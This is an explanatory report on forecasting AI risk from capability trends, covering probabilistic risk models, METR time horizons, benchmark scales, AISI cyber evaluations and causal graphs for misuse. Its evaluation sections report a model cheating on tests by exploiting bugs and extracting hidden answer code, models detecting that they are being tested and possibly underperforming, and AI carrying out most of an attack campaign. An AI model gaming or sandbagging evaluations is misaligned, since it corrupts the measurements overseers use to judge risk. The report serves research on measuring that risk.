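# Forecasting AI risk indicators from capability trends with causal and probabilistic models

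## The parts of a forecast that runs from capability to harm

A capability-based risk forecast uses measurements of what AI systems can do to estimate the harm they will cause or help people cause. The measurements mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers run on one AI model after another. The forecast's final output is something an insurer or a software company could count, such as successful cyberattacks in a year, dollars lost, or failures per million uses. Connecting the measurements to that output requires estimates about attackers, victims and institutions, and most of the difficulty is in making those estimates.

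*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: how many attackers carry it out, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through all its steps, and how much damage a success does. An AI system's benchmark score affects the result only indirectly, because a more capable system might change any of these factors, for instance by letting one person make more attempts in a week or by getting a beginner past a step that used to need an expert.

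In such a chain, the benchmark score is the capability indicator. The number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate are intermediate variables, which lie causally between capability and harm. The yearly loss is a deployment-level risk indicator, a countable quantity that tracks risk once people are using the systems. Terminology varies in the literature, and Murray and colleagues, among others, call the benchmark input a "key risk indicator". That name can cause the confusion their method is meant to remove, so "risk indicator" below always means a real-world count and never a test score.

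### The vocabulary, with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 break-ins a year without significant help from AI, that 2% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000 on average. The groups make 2,000 attempts, 40 succeed, and the loss is $20 million a year. This is the baseline, the estimated level of a variable when AI gives no significant help. If AI tools raise the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 3%, the groups make 3,000 attempts, 90 succeed, and the loss rises to $45 million. The extra $25 million is the uplift. Analysts also express uplift as the ratio of the new loss to the baseline, which is 2.25 here because attempts and the success rate each rose by half and the two increases multiply.

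Baselines will get harder to find as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, because records of unaided attacks will become scarce. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that researchers may then have to recruit participants and run experiments to measure the uplift from AI.

The 2% success rate is uncertain. A probability distribution gives the values that an uncertain quantity might take and the probability of each, such as an even chance that the rate is 1% or 3%. If the average damage is also uncertain, with an even chance of $100,000 or $900,000, the baseline loss has four equally likely values: $2 million, $6 million, $18 million and $54 million. The average is still $20 million, but three of the four values fall below it. A forecast that gave only the average would not show this.

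A dozen uncertain inputs have too many combinations to list by hand, so Monte Carlo simulation samples them. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. If the loss exceeds $100 million in 500 of 10,000 runs, the model gives a 5% chance of a loss that large.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Murray and colleagues quote a compact formula built from such probabilities, which comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*:

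P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 10% and 20% gives 1%. Each probability must fit the conditions of the forecast. If people who misuse AI succeed more often than other attackers, for example, using the success rate of attacks in general as the last number would make the product too low, even if every number were accurate in its own setting.

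A Bayesian network organises many conditional probabilities in a graph. Each node is an uncertain quantity whose distribution depends on the nodes that point to it, and the arrows never form a loop. For example, a node for whether a break-in succeeds might depend on whether the attacker uses AI and whether the target has installed the latest security fixes. That node then has a small table giving the probability of success for each of the four combinations.

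| Chance that the break-in succeeds | Attacker uses AI | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target has installed the fixes | 2% | 1% |
| Target has not | 20% | 10% |

If 80% of targets have the fixes, attackers with AI succeed 5.6% of the time and attackers without it 2.8%. The network can also be used to reason from evidence back to causes. If half of all attackers use AI and investigators learn only that a break-in succeeded, the probability that the attacker used AI rises from one half to two thirds.

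### Why a benchmark score is not a risk

If the AI system in that example and its benchmark score stay the same, but 95% of targets install the fixes instead of 80%, attackers with AI succeed 2.9% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate that attackers without AI achieved before.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses safety engineering's definition of risk, the probability of harm together with its severity, and a capability score measures neither. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks, because harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and a vulnerable target. Benchmarks are imperfect even as measures of capability, because one score can mix several underlying skills and a test that most new models pass no longer distinguishes between those models. According to the International AI Safety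 Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

Most AI companies nonetheless tie their safeguards to capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A finding that a capability can't be ruled out may be a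 very good reason to act, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many attacks will follow or how much harm they will do, so it can't show whether the safeguards it triggers are too weak or stronger than necessary.

Aviation provides an example of a threshold on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years. This threshold limits outcomes per unit of exposure (the amount of use over which incidents are counted), so an engineer can compare it with any estimate in the same units.

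Capability thresholds still have advantages. A developer can test a model before release but cannot observe the criminals who might misuse it, and a rule written in advance is harder to argue away under commercial pressure. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, credits its thresholds with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also says the levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the tests can no longer support a strong argument that risk is low, but they do not show that it is high either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but adds regular reports in which the company must assess, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. This comes closer to measuring the right thing, although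 the policy does not require a numerical assessment.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to model each systemic risk and to estimate the probability and severity of harm with "state-of-the-art" methods. The chapter doesn't prescribe a method and allows a one-word score such as "moderate". The tiers that companies use to judge specified risks are still based on model capabilities.

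### Three questions that people run together

One part of the forecast estimates how capable AI systems will be by a given date. Forecasters can do this by extending a trend in capability indicators, such as the length of the tasks that a system can complete, without predicting harm. Signatories of the EU Code must make this kind of estimate for when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far.

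One part of the forecast estimates the risk at a given level of capability, and it may not include a date for reaching that level. In a template from Murray and colleagues, if a model scores above some level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

Forecasting how much harm will occur by a given date requires the answers to the other two questions, plus forecasts of access (who can get the systems), adoption (how many of them use the systems to attack) and defence (what defenders do meanwhile). In the example of the criminal groups, suppose a capability forecast for some future year gives a 20% chance of low capability, 50% of medium and 30% of high, and the yearly losses at those levels would be $20 million, $45 million and $200 million if every group used the best system available. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected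 loss of $86.5 million. If only 40% of the groups have adopted AI by then and the rest stay at the $20 million baseline, the expected loss drops to $46.6 million. Better defence would lower it further, perhaps below the baseline.

A steep capability trend is therefore not enough to forecast harm. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat flat losses as evidence that a capability poses little risk. Murray and colleagues see it as a strength of numerical models that they can be publicly proven wrong. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly figures show no increase, its builders know that they have to review it. But they may not know what to correct, because flat losses might mean that the estimate of risk at that capability level was wrong, or only that few attackers had adopted the tools yet.

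### Reactors, cyber insurance and causal graphs

Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when US officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear meltdown was. The country had about 50 commercial plants and some 200 reactor-years of operation without a melted core. At 95% confidence, that record could rule out only meltdown rates above about one in 67 per reactor per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated a rate of one in 20,000, about 300 times lower. The additional information came from breaking the accident into its component events and analyzing them.

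Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to have data on them, so the team could estimate the failure rate of a whole system that had never failed. Dependence between the parts can make such an estimate badly wrong. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 if they are independent. If both rely on a power supply that fails once in 1,000, the joint failure becomes about eleven times as likely.

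The study had a rough reception, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts in the commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission disowned the executive summary, which had presented very low probabilities with far more assurance than the limited data allowed. The study had also identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its account of how accidents happen held up better than its headline number, which is a reason for caution about the headline numbers from AI risk models.

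Security analysts later built loss models for computer networks. The best known, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), breaks cyber risk into the frequency of threat events, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. It gives each a distribution and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. The four factors of Murray and colleagues follow much the same pattern. Jackson and colleagues object that some models in this style treat the variables as independent or nearly so. Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, address that objection by including the dependencies in the graph. Pearl also developed a calculus for predicting what happens when someone deliberately changes a variable rather than just observing it, which a regulator needs when considering whether to restrict access to a model.

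### What breaks when the methods move to AI

Rasmussen's team had reason to believe that it had found the accidents that mattered, because a large release of radioactivity could happen only if the fuel melted. General-purpose AI has no comparable event that must come before any large harm. The older methods assume that analysts can specify most of the ways to fail in advance, but this kind of AI works in open-ended settings on tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

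An engineer can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern neural networks do not divide into smaller mechanical parts in this way. Their decision rules are also opaque, which makes them hard to inspect, and change with every round of further training and every release. Reactors changed too, though more slowly. The reactor engineers warned readers not to multiply the 1975 accident rate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later reactors would differ from those in the study. Anthropic reports that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful AI models are available by the time the results arrive.

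FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities stay fairly stable, so they don't provide for an input that improves from month to month or for software that attacks on its own. Bayesian networks can represent a changing capability, but their probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has data for most of them. These networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to model how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

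Researchers disagree about how precise these forecasts can be. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk in a band about an order of magnitude wide, rather than give point probabilities for novel or very rare events. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for every parameter, run the simulation, and hold that the result can support confident claims about total damage. The bands are easier to defend, and they can separate a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. But they usually won't show the effect of a safeguard that cuts the risk in half, and a company choosing between two safeguards may need to detect a difference of about that size.

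## Measuring a capability trend and projecting it forward

To project a capability trend, forecasters first need a scale on which models from 2023 and 2026 both get meaningful scores. Few benchmarks last that long. Most start out too hard for any model and saturate within a year or two, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. Some researchers get around saturation by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, and others by combining many short-lived benchmarks into a single scale.

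### Time horizons

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

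By early 2026 the set had about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any reliability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

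A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon is only 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's early-2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters for risk because an attacker who can easily retry may accept a 50% success rate, while one whose first mistake alerts the victim needs a higher rate.

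The horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it for the time an AI system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

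METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows exponentially, H(T) = H(0) × 2^(T/d), where d is the doubling time. For models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR rejects a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without such a sign the ceiling can't be estimated from the data.

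The time horizon's original doubling time was seven months, or about threefold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that growth had risen to about tenfold per year by early 2026 and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 20, 2026, when METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, which is again tenfold growth per year, and the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about a work week.

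### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale out of benchmarks that already existed. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is METR's curve with a model's capability in place of the log of its time horizon and a benchmark's difficulty in place of the log of task length. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

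The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model X scores 50% on it, so X has capability 0. Model Y scores 73%, so Y has capability 1. Y scores only 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark has difficulty 2. If model Z then scores 50% on the hard benchmark, Z has capability 2, which can be compared with X's capability of 0 although X and Z share no benchmark.

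The real calculation estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing the fit, so they fixed one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

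On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rise was roughly linear, even though the method uses no dates. Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts a capability score C into METR's horizon in minutes, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), with a reasonably good fit (R² = 0.85). The formula puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, somewhat longer than METR measured. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, which means it doubles every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about five months in their main text, which matches the formula at the low end of their interval, 0.45 units a year.

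Under this conversion, a difference of 0.2 units is enough to double a horizon, and the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues extended the line three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A single capability score can't represent skills that develop separately. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Coding probably matters more for forecasting cyberattacks, but forecasters should use a trend in cyber tests where one exists.

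Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues against treating any of these scales as a measure of speed. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one unit of benchmark capability, or one doubling of a horizon, is the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale. Lewis is right that "progress has doubled" can be true on one scale and false on another. The objection matters less for a risk model, which uses the score only to estimate the probability that an attack works and can estimate that probability separately for each level.

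### Where the tests run out

Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the version of the task set it was using then takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, little data shows the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so the estimate comes to depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

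In March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model with a 12-hour horizon, METR measured how much such choices matter. In one test, its researchers changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because without a few careless failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply on hard ones. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five research-engineering tasks. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

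The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the longest horizons by 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of these changes stay inside the published confidence intervals. Those intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction and mainly reflect which tasks are in the set.

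The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than their levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift would move the forecast date for reaching a given level by a little over four months, which is tolerable. However, the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

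METR (2026) had a worse problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

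| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge a model, but because METR used the trend to judge this one, the model can't also serve as a test of the trend.

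The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is even less clear how to score cheating in a hacking test, because much of the skill being tested is finding a way in that the designers overlooked.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and in an AISI experiment a software agent inside a sealed test system worked out which organisation was running it. A model that detects a test could hold back and score too low, or it could behave better than it would in use. A confidence interval computed from the scores would not account for this error.

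Even an accurate score comes from tidy tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Real work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

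Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The first claim looks right. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far short of a work week. The evidence for a growing gap is more mixed. These two horizons imply a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend, but a fit to only two task lengths is crude, and Naam finds much slower growth between June and October at 80% reliability.

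### A doubling time that kept falling

AISI measures time horizons on its own set of cyber tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website, and prefers to measure them at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend.

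Over 24 months, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 8 (three doublings), while a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34 (5.1 doublings). AISI estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. By September 2027, that would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one. Under the November estimate of eight months, the 34-fold increase would take 41 months.

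Dropping any single model from the data changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's software results. This agreement supports the estimate of the past trend, but the remaining uncertainty still has a large effect on projections. Over 24 months, a doubling time of 4.1 months implies a 58-fold increase, while 5.0 months implies a 28-fold increase.

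By May 2026 the AISI tasks were close to saturation. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but attackers can use as many tokens as they like. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so a doubling time holds only for the token limit used to measure it.

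A run of strong models may reflect a new trend or just luck. Ho and colleagues found a break in their data in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested their detection method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, so a detected break is little more than a reason to look more closely.

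The latest evidence of a change in trend comes from METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). An earlier estimate that excluded the newest unreleased models was 1.7, so forecasters who see only public models may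 learn of a change in trend some months late.

### Zero Energy

AISI also builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

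Two models solved the simulation, as AISI announced on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that METR had struggled to measure in June, failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence of a high success rate under the conditions of the test, because a model with a true rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record.

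The conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a router error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and used 73 million tokens, 29 times the token limit in AISI's time-horizon tests.

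Steady progress can take a model from no successes to nothing but successes, which looks like a break in the trend. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets through each step 90% of the time completes 4% of attacks. At 99% per step it completes 74%, and at 99.9% it completes 97%. Tests that give a wider range of scores better show how large the underlying improvement was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of model. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on long attack scenarios, and from 17% to 39% on hard challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult class.

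So the underlying gain was probably large, but less abrupt than it looks on Zero Energy. But AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. Extrapolating a trend line would miss new skills like these. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during 2026, and that progress was still faster than forecast.

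### From a line to a probability distribution

A risk model needs the probability of each level of capability on a given date, and a single line doesn't provide that. A forecaster can get it by adding up doublings:

log₂ H(T) = log₂ H(0) + T/d + J

H(0) is today's horizon, T/d is the number of doublings at the current rate, and J is the number of extra doublings if the trend changes. All three are uncertain for different reasons, and a Monte Carlo simulation can combine their uncertainties.

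As a hypothetical example, suppose today's horizon is 10 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 20, or one doubling in either direction. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every six months, which gives four doublings in 24 months, with a 95% interval of three to five. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, they combine to about 1.4 doublings in either direction. The median forecast for 24 months from now is then 160 hours, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 430.

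The measurement error is the same at every forecast horizon, but the error from the growth rate increases with the horizon. At six months, the growth-rate error is a quarter of a doubling, which is smaller than the measurement error, so better tests would improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate. The two errors are equal at 24 months, and by 48 months the growth-rate error is twice the measurement error.

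The forecast can also include a 20% chance that growth becomes twice as fast after the first year. If growth speeds up this way, there are six doublings in the 24 months instead of four, and the median is 640 hours.

| Horizon after 24 months | Trend continues for certain | 20% chance that growth doubles after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 hours | 17% | 14% |
| 100 to 500 hours | 82% | 71% |
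| Over 500 hours | 1% | 15% |

The overall median rises only from 160 to about 187 hours, but the chance of exceeding 500 hours rises from 1% to 15%. If most of the expected harm comes from the most capable systems, the harm forecast will depend heavily on the 20% probability of faster growth, the input with the least data behind it. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests another near-doubling since October 2025. If both are real, two in under three years would suggest that 20% is too low. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had put the chance of an acceleration like the recent one at about 4%. Growth could also slow, for example if companies can't keep expanding the computing power they use for training, and a complete model would give a slowdown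 its own probability.

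## Drawing the causal graph between capability and harm

Risk modellers use a causal graph to add the attackers, victims and defences that a forecast of time horizons leaves out. They have to choose the graph's structure before they estimate any of its numbers, and Jackson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the structure is hard to change later. New data can correct a wrong estimate, but it rarely shows that the graph is missing a causal link.

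### Nodes, arrows and steps

The graph is easiest to draw starting from the harm. A graph that ends when an employee opens a malicious email needs far fewer nodes than one that ends with the company's losses, but someone then has to connect the opened email to the losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that a scenario specify the starting hazard, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm.

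A variable belongs in the graph if it affects the harm and AI, an attacker or a defender could change it. A variable that affects two others belongs there even if nobody can change it, because without it the two will look independent in the graph. An arrow from A to B means changing A would change B even if B's other causes stayed the same. Leaving the arrow out is the stronger claim, because it means A has no direct effect on B.

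The arrows in a causal graph can go out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill directed an AI coding agent through an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. A graph drawn for the first case would sensibly have an arrow from the human operator's decisions to every step of the attack. Most of those arrows would be wrong for the second case, and adjusting the probabilities would not correct them.

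The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the steps. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI capable enough to raise worries about misaligned goals and escape from control. If there is a 30% chance that AGI becomes feasible, and an 80% chance that someone then builds it, the chance that it exists is 24%. The essay then adds a node for whether people have an incentive to build it, and gives that incentive a 60% probability. If feasible AGI gets built 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it, the chance that AGI exists drops to 17%.

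The finer numbers imply that someone builds feasible AGI 56% of the time, while the coarse estimate was 80%. The essay treats the 24% as an error caused by the missing node, but the two sets of judgements disagree, and adding the node exposed this without showing which was better. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems* doubted that extra detail is worth adding when data are this poor, because a long chain of weakly supported numbers can look more accurate than a short one. Splitting a step makes sense when AI or a safeguard would affect its parts differently, or when someone has data on the parts but not on the whole.

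### Four kinds of graph

Reactor engineers' event trees and fault trees apply fairly directly to AI. In an event tree from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can devise sophisticated phishing schemes but lacks adequate safeguards. The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attacks reach critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

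The most useful product of a fault tree is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. If a disinformation campaign succeeds only when both AI produces convincing fakes and human reviewers miss them, preventing either one stops the campaign.

A Bayesian network does not have to be a tree, so a node can have several causes and several effects. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node, one for decisions and one for the value of outcomes. Suppose a company could spend $50,000 a year on an email filter that would cut its yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 22% to 11%. The filter would reduce the average yearly loss by $110,000, which is more than it costs, so an influence diagram would show a higher expected value for buying it.

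| Graph | What it represents well | What it cannot represent, or only awkwardly |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | The order of events after one starting event | Many causes at once, because each yes-or-no event can double the number of branches |
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that are enough to cause one event | Order, partial failure, and new evidence that changes the probabilities |
| Bayesian network | Shared causes, and reasoning from causes to effects or back | Loops, and the costs and benefits of a decision |
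| Influence diagram | The same as a Bayesian network, plus one party's choices | Loops, and opponents who pursue goals of their own |

Modellers often combine these forms. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree for the causes of a critical event to an event tree for its consequences. System-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering, represents loops of control and feedback and identifies unsafe actions, but it doesn't calculate their probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which form suits which AI risk, and groups that model the same threat in different forms will struggle to compare their results.

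A Bayesian network seems the best default for modeling misuse, where one AI system affects many steps of an attack at once. For a short sequence with a clear order, an event tree gives the same answer and is easier to check.

### A phishing network

In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues want to know when AI gives attackers an intolerable advantage over defenders. They divide that broad question into six areas, such as vulnerability discovery, credential theft and social engineering (tricking people rather than machines). Within social engineering they choose phishing and list these nodes:

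- AI Linguistic Mastery, or how well the AI writes
- Threat-Actor Profile
- Lure Credibility, or how convincing the email is
- Defense Detection Rate
- Defender Adaptation Speed

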